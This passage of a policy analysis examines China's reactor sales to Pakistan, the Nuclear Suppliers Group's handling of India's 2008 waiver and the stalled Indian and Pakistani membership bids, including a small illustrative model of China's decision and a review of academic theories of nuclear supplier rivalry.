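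A shortage of money has probably slowed Pakistan's reactor programme more than the suppliers' rules have. In its 2005 energy plan, Pakistan aimed for 8,800 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030. Chashma-5 will bring the total to about 4,730 megawatts, slightly over half the target. IDSA predicted in 2013 that the group would not stop further Chinese sales and that finance would be the only real constraint. In July 2023, the month of the groundbreaking, Pakistan needed a $3 billion bailout from the International Monetary Fund, and Sharif thanked China for rolling over more than $5 billion in debts.

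### What the reactors add to Pakistan's weapons programme

Critics often say the sales help Pakistan make nuclear weapons. Curtis lists three ways civil reactors can do this: producing plutonium, providing highly enriched uranium from spent fuel, and training people. The second does not apply here, because these reactors run on low-enriched uranium and their spent fuel is even less enriched.

Plutonium is a more serious concern, because any reactor of this size makes a lot of it, but inspection is an obstacle to using it in weapons. The safeguards agreement for Karachi-2 and Karachi-3 covers the reactors, the fuel China supplies and any nuclear material produced in them, including material made later from that plutonium. Pakistan has promised not to use any of this for nuclear weapons or "any other military purpose". Any copies of the reactors that Pakistan built would also come under safeguards.

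Pakistan could break the agreement, but it would gain little. The inspectors would probably notice the missing fuel, and China could stop fuelling reactors that produce a sizeable share of the country's electricity. Pakistan also has no need to take this risk, since it already makes plutonium at Khushab, where there are no inspectors. In 2016 the Congressional Research Service wrote that Pakistan was still producing material for weapons and appeared to be expanding its production plants (cited in Rediff, *China broke NSG norms to help Pakistan whose nukes aren't safe*, 2016). Karachi-2 and Karachi-3 cannot have contributed to that production, because neither generated any power before 2021.

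The worry that imported fuel would free domestic uranium for bombs was reasonable in India's case, because India already ran power reactors on its own scarce uranium.

The argument that imported fuel frees domestic uranium is much less convincing for Pakistan's Chinese reactors, because China supplies the enriched uranium along with the reactors, and Pakistan would not have needed it without them. The fuel for Karachi-2 frees domestic uranium only if Pakistan would otherwise have built a comparable reactor and fuelled it from its own mines. That seems unlikely, because Pakistan relied on China for the design, the construction and most of the money.

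Training is the hardest of these effects to measure. Pakistani contacts told Hibbs that their country's engineers had done most of the safety upgrades and site-specific design for the small reactors at Chashma. Some of those skills would be useful at Khushab. But Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons before Chashma-1 started up, so the later reactors gave it experience in a field where it already had capable people. The civil and military programmes also have close institutional ties. The head of the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, attended the first pouring of concrete at Chashma-5, though his presence is not evidence that anyone is diverting material.

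The sales therefore seem to add some expertise and very little material to the weapons programme. Some observers cited by the Congressional Research Service also warned that militants could attack the power stations or steal spent fuel. Pakistani officials said they were confident in the plants' security and had no plans to move the fuel.

### Did the objections weaken?

India and the United States both objected to the Karachi sale in 2013. India protested in Beijing and to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and its foreign secretary, Sujata Singh, said in October that the reactors were "a matter of concern for India". But India's deputy national security adviser said every country was entitled to progress and the reactors were for civilian purposes. A State Department official told the Washington Free Beacon that the sale went beyond what the group had grandfathered in 2004. The official said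 members had discussed it at recent meetings and the United States would keep raising it.

Curtis blamed the Obama administration for being too soft on the sale of Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, which made it harder to argue against the Karachi reactors. This criticism is partly fair. The administration had objected to the earlier sale, but China had learned that it could ignore the objection with few consequences.

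The American wording was firmer in 2015 than in 2010, when the State Department said that the new reactors appeared to exceed the cooperation grandfathered in 2004. An official assessment sent to Congress in 2015 called every reactor after Chashma-2 "inconsistent with Chinese commitments", as Senator Bob Corker noted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Corker Opening Statement at Hearing on Renewal of U.S.-China Civil Nuclear Agreement*. Jha (2015), in *China building N-plants in Pak inconsistent with NGS rules*, reports that Thomas Countryman, the assistant secretary of state, told the same hearing that members had never agreed to "an open-ended clause" and that Washington had raised the matter with China.

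But the administration had submitted that assessment to support a new agreement on nuclear trade with China. Countryman told the senators that China's nonproliferation record had improved markedly since 1985, but acknowledged that its supply of reactors to Pakistan contravened its commitments, according to Physics Today's *Renewal of Sino-US nuclear accord in question*. The United States was willing to say that China was breaking the group's rules, but not to make its own nuclear trade with China conditional on China stopping.

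In 2016 the Arms Control Association gave China an F for its export controls, partly because of the reactors. Public criticism since then is harder to find, particularly of Chashma-5. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), updated in May, emphasises exports by Chinese companies to Iran and North Korea and China's acquisition of American nuclear technology. It still mentions the five reactors at Chashma as a concern in Congress, according to Defence Industry Europe's *CRS report warns Chinese entities continue to support Iran, North Korea*. This doesn't show that American diplomats protested when Pakistan signed the Chashma-5 contract in 2023.

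The Nuclear Suppliers Group's public silence is weak evidence either way, because China could block any statement criticising its own sales. IDSA predicted in 2013 that some members would strongly contest the Karachi sale, but that the group might not hold a special meeting about it like the one it held in 2000 over Russian fuel for Tarapur.

Pakistan's foreign ministry called the IAEA board's unanimous approval of a safeguards agreement for Chashma-5 a sign of "the international community's continued confidence" (*International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors approves Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). But the board, which included Pakistan (Dawn, 2026), was deciding only how to inspect the reactor, and builders had poured the first concrete 14 months earlier. The United States had supported safeguards for Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 in 2011 while opposing their sale, so the unanimous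 vote does not show that it accepted the sale of Chashma-5.

The United States did not soften its legal position between 2010 and 2015 and has shown no sign of withdrawing it since, but it probably put less public effort into pressing it. More than seven years passed between the 2017 agreement and the first concrete at Chashma-5. If the United States or India pressed China privately during that time, neither has said so prominently.

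## India's and Pakistan's applications to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 2016, when China was already building a large reactor at Karachi, India and Pakistan each applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China withheld its consent so that India could not join alone, rather than giving Pakistan something to match American support for India. The dispute has kept both countries out of the group, although the earlier waiver and reactor deals had increased nuclear trade for both.

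### What a vote adds to a waiver

The 2008 waiver lets India buy from the group's members. If India joined, it could also block any of the group's decisions, including a waiver or membership for Pakistan, because the group decides by consensus. It could not stop China's reactor sales to Pakistan, since China says it needs nobody's permission for them.

The group's export guidelines cover sales to members as well as to outsiders, according to its own description of its rules, which the IAEA published in May 2026. A member without full-scope safeguards would therefore still need a waiver to import a reactor. India has a waiver, but Pakistan does not. If both joined on the same day, India could buy from every supplier in the group, while Pakistan would still depend on China and would need India's consent to get a waiver of its own.

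Even without an Indian veto, Pakistan had little chance of a waiver while the United States opposed one. But American opposition could end, and an Indian veto would probably last much longer.

India would gain less from membership than its campaign suggests. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, points out that the waiver already covers the reactors, fuel and engineering services India wants for its inspected plants. None of the 12 nuclear plants India had planned with American and French companies had materialised, and officials from the governments involved told Hibbs that the main obstacle was India's law on liability for accidents. India also does not need a vote in the group to protect its waiver, because revoking it would take a consensus. Membership would let India help decide which goods to control and who qualifies to buy them, but much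 of the attraction seems to be status. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, puts strategic legitimacy first among India's aims.

### From Obama's endorsement to Seoul

The United States endorsed Indian membership in 2010, as Arms Control Today's *Export Group Mulls Membership Terms* (2017) recalls. The group already had guidance on new members, which it had adopted in 2001, partly, according to Hibbs, because some governments expected India to apply one day. Members should consider whether a candidate:

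- can supply the goods the group controls
- follows the guidelines
- has export controls with a basis in law
- belongs to the NPT, one of several regional treaties, or an "equivalent" agreement, and complies with it
- supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction

These are factors to consider "among others", so the guidance does not strictly require a candidate to belong to the NPT. France took part in the group's first meetings in 1975 but did not join the treaty until 1992. All 48 current members are parties, however, and in 2016 Hibbs, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the decision on whether to admit countries outside the treaty unprecedented. In June 2011 he had written that more governments were unwilling to accept Indian membership than had resisted the waiver.

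Pakistan applied on 19 May 2016, about a week after India, according to IDSA's *India and the NSG Membership*. Participants told Hibbs that China had encouraged Pakistan to apply in step with India. This is fairly direct evidence that China was trying to match a rival's move, but it comes from unnamed diplomats, and Pakistan had been demanding equal treatment for a decade without needing encouragement.

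Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the group, recommended a special session on the applications, and the members discussed them on 9 June. At their annual plenary in Seoul on 23 and 24 June, they agreed only to keep talking about the technical, legal and political aspects of admitting countries outside the NPT, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

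Accounts differ on who blocked India's application. Hibbs cites some that blame China alone, while the Arms Control Association reported that China and several other states insisted on NPT membership as a key criterion. Both may be right, because China, unlike the holdouts of 2008, was apparently willing to be the last state objecting, which made it pointless to press the others.

China's motives for holding out against India's membership can only be inferred. The 2008 waiver had left China's nuclear trade with Pakistan intact and given India no say over Pakistan's admission to the group. Because the group admits members by consensus, membership would have given India a permanent veto over Pakistan's admission. More countries also held out alongside China than on the final night of the waiver talks in Vienna.

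India did join three other export control regimes. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016 and, within two years, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons. None of the three requires members to comply with the NPT. China belongs to none of them, so it could not vote against India's admission.

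### China's demand for one rule for all

On 11 November 2016 the group's members met in Vienna to discuss applicants outside the NPT. The same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016) that the members should first agree on a formula that was "non-discriminatory and applicable to all non-NPT states", and only then consider individual countries.

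This two-step approach was a reasonable answer to India's special treatment in 2008, and it would also have covered Israel. But it gave China two chances to refuse, once over the formula and again over each applicant. China also said that a formula must not harm the nonproliferation system built around the NPT or contradict customary international law on nonproliferation, and a government could use either condition to reject almost any text.

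China's earlier insistence on NPT membership would have excluded Pakistan as well as India. Its November position could have let both in. Neither position would have let India in alone, which was probably China's main concern, though China may also have been moving towards a compromise.

India wanted the group's members to judge it on its own record, as they had in 2008, while Pakistan, like China, wanted criteria that applied to everyone.

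### Grossi's nine commitments

After Seoul, South Korea took over as chair and Grossi continued to consult the members. Hibbs writes that he worked closely with American officials on terms that would admit India and could also apply to later candidates, including Pakistan. On 6 December 2016 he circulated a two-page draft and asked for comments within six days. The text, published in the Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*, contains nine commitments. In substance, an applicant would:

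- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from the rest, declare them to the IAEA, and accept safeguards and an additional protocol for them
- use nothing it imported from members in uninspected facilities
- conduct no nuclear tests, and describe its plans for supporting the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which neither India nor Pakistan has signed
- work towards the elimination of nuclear weapons
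- join a consensus of all the other members on any later application from a country outside the NPT

The Arms Control Association, which opposed the draft, argued that it required nothing of India beyond what India had promised in 2008. That seems right, except for the final commitment, which could not have been in a waiver for a non-member. Pakistan would have had to formally separate its facilities and bring an additional protocol into force, so India could have joined well before Pakistan.

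The last commitment was meant to stop India from vetoing Pakistan, but it would have applied only once every other member had agreed. It also referred to applications, which in context means applications to join. On that reading, India could have kept the commitment by letting Pakistan join, then blocked the waiver that Pakistan needed to import reactors. If India had broken the commitment, punishing it would presumably have required a consensus that included India. Hibbs also notes that an agreement not to vote against a rival would compromise the consensus rule.

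Pakistan objected to the draft before officially seeing it. A foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 December that the draft was reportedly based on India's 2008 exemption, and that this would be "clearly discriminatory". He repeated Pakistan's call for a criteria-based approach, as Dawn's *Pakistan rejects new formula for NSG membership* also reported. Within the group, one government objected to the procedure and others thought the draft favoured India.

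Supporters of the NPT objected instead that the draft did not require applicants to sign the test ban treaty, which every existing member had signed. Under the draft, a nuclear test could lead to suspension of trade or loss of membership, but neither was automatic. Japan had recently secured a stricter condition in a side note to its nuclear agreement with India, under which, according to the Arms Control Association, an Indian test would automatically suspend cooperation.

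The proposals would have left India and Pakistan in quite different positions:

| Formula | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| NPT membership required | Stays out but keeps its waiver | Stays out, and India gets no veto |
| India judged on its own record | Joins and gains a veto | Stays out and faces an Indian veto |
| Grossi's draft | Could join soon with few new commitments | Could join later, but would still need a waiver that India could block |
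| Same criteria and same date of entry for both | Joins, but Pakistan gains a veto too | Joins with a veto, but still needs a waiver to import |

India and Pakistan could both tolerate the stalemate, so neither had much reason to accept a formula that favoured the other. India already had the waiver. China was still supplying Pakistan with reactors, and Pakistan also benefited from India having no vote in the group.

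### Dalton and Hibbs's criteria

In June 2011, Dalton and Hibbs, writing with Perkovich, had proposed general criteria for which countries could buy reactors. Hibbs thought the group could also apply the criteria to membership and use them to set stricter requirements for new members.

That November, Dalton discussed the idea with a panel of Chinese experts in Beijing, using Pakistan as the test case. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2011), he wanted Pakistan to follow the same guidelines as India. It would declare its nuclear facilities to the IAEA, sign and implement an additional protocol, maintain its moratorium on tests, not transfer enrichment and reprocessing technology, and keep its export controls up to date.

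He added conditions beyond those in India's waiver. He said Pakistan should join the convention on nuclear terrorism, follow the IAEA's advice on protecting nuclear material, and open its plants to safety reviews by foreign peers. He also said it lacked an independent nuclear regulator. He doubted that Pakistan could accept a treaty ending the production of bomb material, since it was expanding its plutonium production. But he said a country had to show nuclear restraint to qualify for trade. He also wanted Pakistan to do more against terrorism, citing frequent reports that it supported militant groups abroad.

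The last condition was understandable but aimed at one country. If members could add a condition for each applicant they distrusted, the criteria would not be very general. Dalton partly answered this worry by saying that India and Pakistan must have the same criteria, pathway and timing for joining the group.

Most of the Chinese replies did not address the proposed conditions. Dalton had warned that an earthquake, flood or terrorist attack at a Chinese-built plant in Pakistan could hurt China's nuclear business at home and abroad. One expert thought this unlikely because China had a perfect safety record. Dalton replied that both countries had good records but Pakistan was not currently a safe place to operate reactors. The suggestion that the United States should lead by example came with a proposal to build up the criteria in layers so that countries could comply more easily. The published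 summary records no Chinese objection to any particular condition and no offer to support the conditions.

### Why criteria might have helped, and why neither patron adopted them

If the group had adopted general criteria, members would have argued about the conditions once, and each outside country would then have decided whether to meet them. The United States could have supported India without asking for a favour that China also wanted for Pakistan. Pakistan would have known what it had to do, and China would have had a weaker excuse for selling outside the rules. The group could also have used the prospect of trade or membership to get new commitments from India and Pakistan.

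South Asian Voices' *Criteria Based Approach Will Not Help Pakistan Join NSG* argues that members would still have to agree by consensus on whether an applicant met the criteria. It compares Pakistan with Kazakhstan, which had trouble joining the Australia Group even though that group has published criteria and Kazakhstan says it meets them all. Criteria end the bargaining only if they leave little room for judgment. Members can easily check whether an additional protocol is in force, but they could argue indefinitely about whether a government has shown nuclear restraint.

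The United States had little reason to want criteria that treated both countries equally. Strict criteria, such as signing the test ban treaty, would exclude India, and looser ones might eventually admit Pakistan. Berman's suggestion to Congress in 2005 had posed the same problem. Washington supported Grossi's draft, which was worded as general criteria but matched promises India had already made.

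China endorsed general criteria in principle, and its delegation briefed the other members on its own paper in November 2016, but its public statement that month did not list any requirements for applicants. Demanding criteria without ever agreeing on them served China better than any criteria the group was likely to adopt, because strict ones might have excluded Pakistan and lenient ones would have admitted India. Criteria for reactor sales would also have attached conditions to a trade that China was already conducting without any.

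### The applications in 2026

Hibbs wrote in 2024 that the group had made no decisions on membership since 2018. Batool (2023), in *Player or pawn?*, reported that the 2022 and 2023 plenaries ended without agreement on India or Pakistan. Jordan and Namibia, both parties to the NPT, have also applied, so the dispute over that treaty cannot fully explain the lack of decisions.

Countries other than China also stand in the way. Participants told Hibbs that significant suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not support admitting either country at that time, although some had officially endorsed India in principle. China's opposition lets these governments support India in public without having to vote. An official from one of them said India had been "difficult" in the export control groups it had already joined. Pakistan belonged to none of those groups and had little record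 of administering nuclear export controls. Its continuing trade with Chinese suppliers also worried some members.

American officials told Hibbs that during Donald Trump's first term India had become less interested in joining soon, and that it had not strongly urged the Biden administration to make its membership a priority again. Participants felt no pressure from China on Pakistan's behalf.

The group's recent public statements give no sign of progress on either application. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025), from the July 2025 plenary in Cape Town, does not mention them, although earlier statements had at least noted that consideration was continuing. It is only four paragraphs long, so the omission may mean little. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of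 the Chair* (Tropepi, 2026), delivered at the NPT conference in May 2026, reviewed the group's work since 2022 and did not mention the applications either.

There is no public sign that either country has withdrawn its application. India continues to collect endorsements, most recently in June 2026, when Narendra Modi visited Slovakia and the two governments issued a joint statement. An ANI news agency report in India Gazette, *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, presented this as support for India's bid, but in the statement Slovakia promised only a "constructive approach".

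## Whether the waiver for India caused the sales to Pakistan

China was clearly reacting to India when it refused to let India join the Nuclear Suppliers Group alone. Its reasons for selling reactors to Pakistan are harder to work out. China agreed to build Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 within weeks of the 2008 waiver, but it had been supplying Pakistan with reactors since 1991, long before the US offered India a nuclear deal.

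Perhaps the waiver induced the sales, and China would otherwise have respected the condition of full-scope safeguards. Or perhaps China would have sold the reactors anyway, because Pakistan was an old partner and a counterweight to India, and because Chinese companies wanted to export. A view in between is that China already wanted to sell, and the waiver lowered the political cost and supplied an excuse. These explanations lead to different expectations:

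| Explanation | Timing | Stated reasons | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The waiver induced the sales | No offers before the US–India deal, sales soon after the waiver | Pakistan should get what India got | Roughly what India received |
| China would have sold anyway | Sales whenever Pakistan had the money and China had a design | Old ties, energy needs, safeguards | Whatever Chinese companies could build |
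| The waiver made selling cheaper | Plans before the waiver, firm commitments after it | Whichever reason attracts least opposition | Growing as objections fail |

### China's restraint from 2004 to 2008

The best evidence that the waiver led to the sales is that China signed no deal to sell Pakistan a new reactor between joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in June 2004 and the waiver in September 2008. Hibbs wrote in June 2010 that Pakistan had been seeking Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 since 2004 and that China "hasn't obliged". He thought China was ready to press the issue only now that foreign companies were about to sell to India. In his view, the precedent of the US–India deal had made this possible.

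But part of the delay had nothing to do with the group's rules. China did not start building Chashma-2 until December 2005. If IDSA is right that China offered Pakistan 1,000-megawatt reactors in 2006, China was proposing large new sales two years before the waiver. The offer came after Bush and Singh announced their deal in July 2005, so it could have been a reaction to India, but it suggests that China was not simply obeying the rules until others changed them.

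The agreement of October 2008 also came only a month after the waiver. Two governments are unlikely to conceive and settle a two-reactor deal that quickly, so they had probably discussed it before. Pakistan had elected a new president, Asif Ali Zardari, on the day of the waiver, and he made a state visit to Beijing in October, when his country was running out of foreign currency. China might have wanted to announce something for his visit even without the waiver.

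China agreed to sell Pakistan two reactors in the 13 years to 2004 and five more in the nine years after the 2008 waiver. But China's nuclear industry also grew rapidly over the same period. Hibbs (2010) pointed out in *China Can't Break the Rules* that 60 percent of the reactors then under construction in the world were in China, and called the plan to build the two reactors emblematic of Beijing's "growing nuclear assertiveness". Chinese companies were investing billions of dollars in equipment factories and would later need export markets. An industry growing that fast would probably have sought more sales to its one established foreign customer even without India's waiver.

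### The two justifications

According to a Carnegie Endowment brief, Chinese officials said in April 2010 that political developments in South Asia, including the US–India deal and the suppliers' exemption for India, justified the sale. In September the Chinese foreign ministry cited the 2003 agreement with Pakistan instead and did not mention India.

These justifications contradict each other. If China promised Pakistan the two reactors in 2003, it committed to the sale two years before Bush and Singh announced their deal, so the sale was not a response to that deal. If China sold the reactors in response to the 2008 waiver, it had made no earlier binding promise that the grandfather clause could protect.

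China could reconcile the two by saying that the 2003 agreement allowed further reactors without promising them, and that the waiver gave it a reason to go ahead. This is coherent and may be what happened. But it helps China legally only if a general permission to trade counts as an agreement under the grandfather clause. China would also be conceding that it decided on the sales after the 2003 agreement.

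Citing the 2003 agreement also let China avoid a vote in the group, so the official reason is poor evidence of its motive. The reason that officials gave in April is somewhat better evidence, because it did not help their legal case. But it was also a convenient complaint about the United States, and a government that had always planned to sell could have made it just as easily.

### A model of the choice

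A small model makes it clearer what China's restraint can and cannot prove. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a supplier gains *b* by exempting its partner from a rule. It pays a political cost *d*₁ if it is the first power to do so and a lower cost *d*₂ if a rival has already exempted a partner of its own. The supplier sells if its gain exceeds its cost. With *d*₁ = 10 and *d*₂ = 4, three values of *b* give three different results:

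| Gain from selling (*b*) | Net result if first (*b* − 10) | Net result if second (*b* − 4) | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −7 | −1 | Never sells |
| 6 | −4 | 2 | Sells only after its rival's exemption |
| 12 | 2 | 8 | Sells in either case |

The rival's exemption induces a sale only when *b* lies between *d*₂ and *d*₁, as it does when *b* = 6. When *b* = 12, the supplier would sell even without the exemption, so the exemption only reduces the political damage to the supplier by 6.

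The suppliers' guidelines are not law, although the Project 2049 Institute's *A Sino-Pakistan Nuclear Deal?* (2010) called the sale a violation of international law. The consequences of breaking the guidelines are therefore political, but they could still be substantial. China wanted to be accepted as a responsible exporter, and American companies were deeply involved in its own nuclear programme under an agreement with Washington. Breaking the rule first would have put some of this goodwill at risk.

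After the waiver, the United States was in a weaker position to complain. Curtis recalled that when China first indicated it would go ahead with Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, a senior State Department official said only that the United States was "studying" the proposal. She thought American officials hoped their acquiescence would placate China and Pakistan over the India deal. Curtis was criticising the administration and inferring its officials' hopes, and those officials did object to the sale later that year. But if she was right, the India deal directly made the sale easier for China by softening the initial American response.

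China's sales before 2004 show only that it saw some value in supplying Pakistan, not whether its *b* was nearer 6 or 12. It agreed to supply Chashma-1 and Chashma-2 before it joined the group, when the full-scope safeguards condition did not bind it and it stood to lose much less than *d*₁.

At first sight the pause after 2004 points to 6, since China stopped signing contracts once the rule applied and resumed when India had its waiver. But a supplier with a *b* of 12 would also have paused. From July 2005, China could see that the United States was trying to change the rule for India. If it sold at once, it would gain 2. If it waited and the waiver passed, it would gain 8, and if the waiver failed, it could still sell for a gain of 2. With a probability *p* that the waiver would pass, waiting was worth:

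8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 6*p*

At even odds that comes to 5, so waiting was better unless the delay reduced China's payoff by more than 3. Russia also waited for the waiver before signing a deal for more reactors at Kudankulam.

China was under the rule with no prospect of an Indian exemption for only 13 months, from June 2004 to July 2005. It signed for no new reactor in that time, but this proves very little because the period was so short and China had only just signed for Chashma-2, which it had not started building.

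### How the waiver could have raised the gain

*b* is fixed in the model, but the waiver probably increased it. Before 2008, a Chinese refusal would have left Pakistan under the same restriction as India. Afterwards, it would have left only Pakistan restricted, while Pakistan's leaders were loudly demanding equal treatment. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, describes Pakistan turning to China after the United States declined to give it a similar deal. The council dates the Chinese deal to its announcement in 2010, but China had agreed to the reactors in 2008. Bush had already turned Pakistan down in 2006, before China agreed, so the American refusal may well have made the Chinese reactors more valuable to Pakistan, and pleasing Pakistan more valuable to China.

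If this effect was strong, the waiver could have led China to sell even if *b* was low to begin with. For example, if *b* rose from 3 to 6, China would have refused to sell before the waiver, whether it was first or second, and agreed afterward. Nobody outside the Chinese government can measure such a change, and Pakistan's requests before the waiver suggest that *b* was already considerable. Still, counting only the reduction in political damage would understate the waiver's effect.

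The assumption that China was the second supplier to break the rule is also debatable. The United States had the group's consent and so did not break it. Russia's fuel shipment to Tarapur in 2001 was a better precedent for a breach, and it showed that a supplier could get away with ignoring the rule. The waiver mattered more than Russia's breach, probably because it came from the government most likely to lead opposition to a Chinese sale. Having obtained the waiver, the United States was in an awkward position to defend the rule.

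### What China sold compared with what India received

If China was matching what the United States had done for India, it did so only in part, with little effort to give Pakistan formal equality with India. It sold Pakistan reactors but has never applied for a waiver that would let Pakistan buy from every supplier in the group, as India can.

India has not obtained a working reactor from an American or French company under the waiver. China has built four reactors that Pakistan ordered after 2008, with a combined capacity of 2,880 megawatts, and is building a fifth. If China had been matching American deliveries to India, it should have slowed down when none came. Instead it agreed to three more reactors, all much larger than the first two. Russia was still building reactors in India, so China could have been matching what India gained from the waiver overall. But a simpler explanation for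 the Karachi sale is that Chinese companies needed a first foreign customer for their new design.

The 2010 sale of Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 also made the later sales easier, because China suffered little for it. In the model, this is a second fall in the expected penalty for selling. The waiver may have contributed by making the 2010 sale easier, but its direct influence on the Karachi and Chashma-5 sales was probably small.

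The in-between explanation therefore fits the record best. China wanted to sell Pakistan more reactors before the waiver, and the waiver made it easier to do so and harder for Washington to object. It probably brought forward the agreement on Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. Without it, China would probably still have built them, perhaps a few years later and with more trouble in the group. This judgement is counterfactual, and two kinds of document could overturn it. A Chinese record from 2004 or early 2005 showing that China refused Pakistan because of the group's rules would strengthen the case for inducement. A 2003 agreement that named the two reactors would leave almost no case for inducement.

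### Competition for buyers

Political scientists have studied rivalry among nuclear suppliers over a much longer period. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that suppliers compete for market share and that buyers exploit this to get better prices, better technology and looser conditions. Great powers want to limit sales that could help a buyer make weapons. They do this best by organising suppliers into a cartel, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but intense rivalry among the great powers makes a cartel hard to run.

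To test this, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enrichment or reprocessing. She then compared changes in the market with the spread of nuclear weapons. Seven of the ten states that have built these weapons did so between 1945 and 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union were intense rivals and had no effective cartel. Two followed between 1975 and 1990, and only North Korea between 1991 and 2014.

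Her account of India in the 1950s shows how competition can produce an exemption. The United States had a policy of not exporting nuclear knowledge, materials or technology, but it made an exception for India, partly because it feared that France would dominate the Indian market. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the Americans were arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials neither confirmed nor denied that they had reached an agreement in Moscow, and later told the Americans about the benefits the Soviet Union could provide. India got better finance, technology and terms from Washington than it would have from Moscow.

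Pakistan could not play suppliers off against each other in 2008, because only China would sell it power reactors. Gheorghe accepts that a buyer with one supplier cannot use this tactic. The waiver gave India access to several suppliers but brought Pakistan no new ones, so it cannot have pushed China into a bidding contest over Pakistan. If the waiver influenced China, it did so by changing how much authority the rules had and how Pakistan felt about them.

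Gheorghe's dates fit the case poorly too. She treats 1991 to 2014 as a period in which the United States was the only great power and could impose its terms on suppliers. The publisher's summary of her later book, *Market of Doom*, describes the same years as "tightly controlled". But those years include the waiver, the sale of Chashma-3 and Chashma-4, and the Karachi deal of 2013. In her account of a cartel, a transfer does not go ahead if one member opposes it or the group does not grant a waiver. China built Chashma-3 even though the United States opposed it and the group granted no waiver.

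In her defence, she writes mainly about enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, and China did not supply that with the reactors. She also says that China has been undermining one of the group's main rules by selling to Pakistan, and she explains its export policy by the profits a rising power can make. This supports the view that China would have sold the reactors without the waiver for India. But she does not explain why the cartel's strongest member would use its influence to loosen the rules, as the United States did for India. Her theory is also, in the words of a 2020 ISSF review, an "international system-level explanation", so it cannot settle why China made a particular agreement in October 2008.

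### Competition for the loyalty of partners

*Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) applies more closely to the relationship between China and Pakistan. It examines how two great powers, each with its own group of subordinate states, influence each other. A power may shame its rival into treating partners better, outbid it with a more generous offer, or cooperate with it to limit the risks of competition.

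They find all three in the 1950s. Soviet criticism helped motivate Atoms for Peace, the American nuclear assistance programme that Eisenhower announced in 1953, which was meant to strengthen partners' loyalty and attract new ones. The Soviet Union then tried to outbid it with its own programme. According to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), a summary of the article, the recipients of such sharing included allies such as France and China. Finally, the two superpowers cooperated in creating the IAEA because sharing nuclear technology threatened their dominance over the states they were helping.

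China's sales to Pakistan are the clearest nuclear case of one power matching another's generosity. They support the idea that a patron may respond to what a rival gives its partners even when the two are not competing for the same contract. China's complaints about American double standards resemble shaming, and it had reason to fear that Pakistan would feel neglected if only India gained. But the Soviet Union faced no full-scope safeguards condition when it responded to Atoms for Peace, so it faced no consequences for breaking one. China had also supplied Pakistan for years before the United States made India any offer that China could try to outbid.

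The cooperation that followed in the 1950s has no real equivalent after 2008, because the United States and China never agreed on common criteria for India and Pakistan.

### When rivals cooperate

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use game theory to explain why the two superpowers worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that most countries accepted the NPT voluntarily because they preferred a world with few nuclear states. The superpowers had to coerce only the rest, which kept enforcement manageable. They support this with documents from the treaty's negotiation and data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply.

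The superpowers had learned that nuclear-armed allies could disobey them, as France and China had. Julia Macdonald, reviewing the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), explains that the superpowers colluded to share the burden of enforcement and to avoid being exploited by each other. A power that restrains its own partners loses out if its rival does not do the same.

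The inducement explanation is most plausible if China was restraining itself over Pakistan on the understanding that the United States would not conduct nuclear trade with India. The waiver would then have ended that arrangement, and continued restraint would have meant forgoing sales under a rule that Washington no longer applied to its own partner. But there is little evidence of any such understanding. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group only after securing Chashma-2, and it intended to go on supplying Pakistan.

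The theory is also about stopping countries from getting nuclear weapons, which India and Pakistan both already had by 2008. China could sell Pakistan power reactors under inspection and still oppose the spread of weapons elsewhere, as it did when it voted for sanctions on Iran in June 2010. Cooperation can therefore break down over one rule without breaking down over the others.

Historians also disagree about why the superpowers cooperated. In the same forum, Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China was decisive. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's nuclear parity with the United States, which made both countries vulnerable, and to Soviet fears about West Germany. Macdonald asks whether China will share the Soviet Union's desire to collude with the United States. China's sales to Pakistan suggest that it will not collude at Pakistan's expense, at least where it thinks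 the danger is small.

### AUKUS

China has not matched every exemption with one of its own. One it has not matched is AUKUS, a partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Under it, Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines, with the first due in the early 2030s. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but their reactors use highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs.

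AUKUS differs from the Indian and Pakistani cases because Australia belongs to the NPT and accepts full-scope safeguards. The plan relies on paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which lets a state take nuclear material out of ordinary safeguards while using it for a military purpose that the treaty does not forbid, such as propulsion. This exemption was written into the rules from the start, but no country has yet used it, and governments disagree about how it should work.

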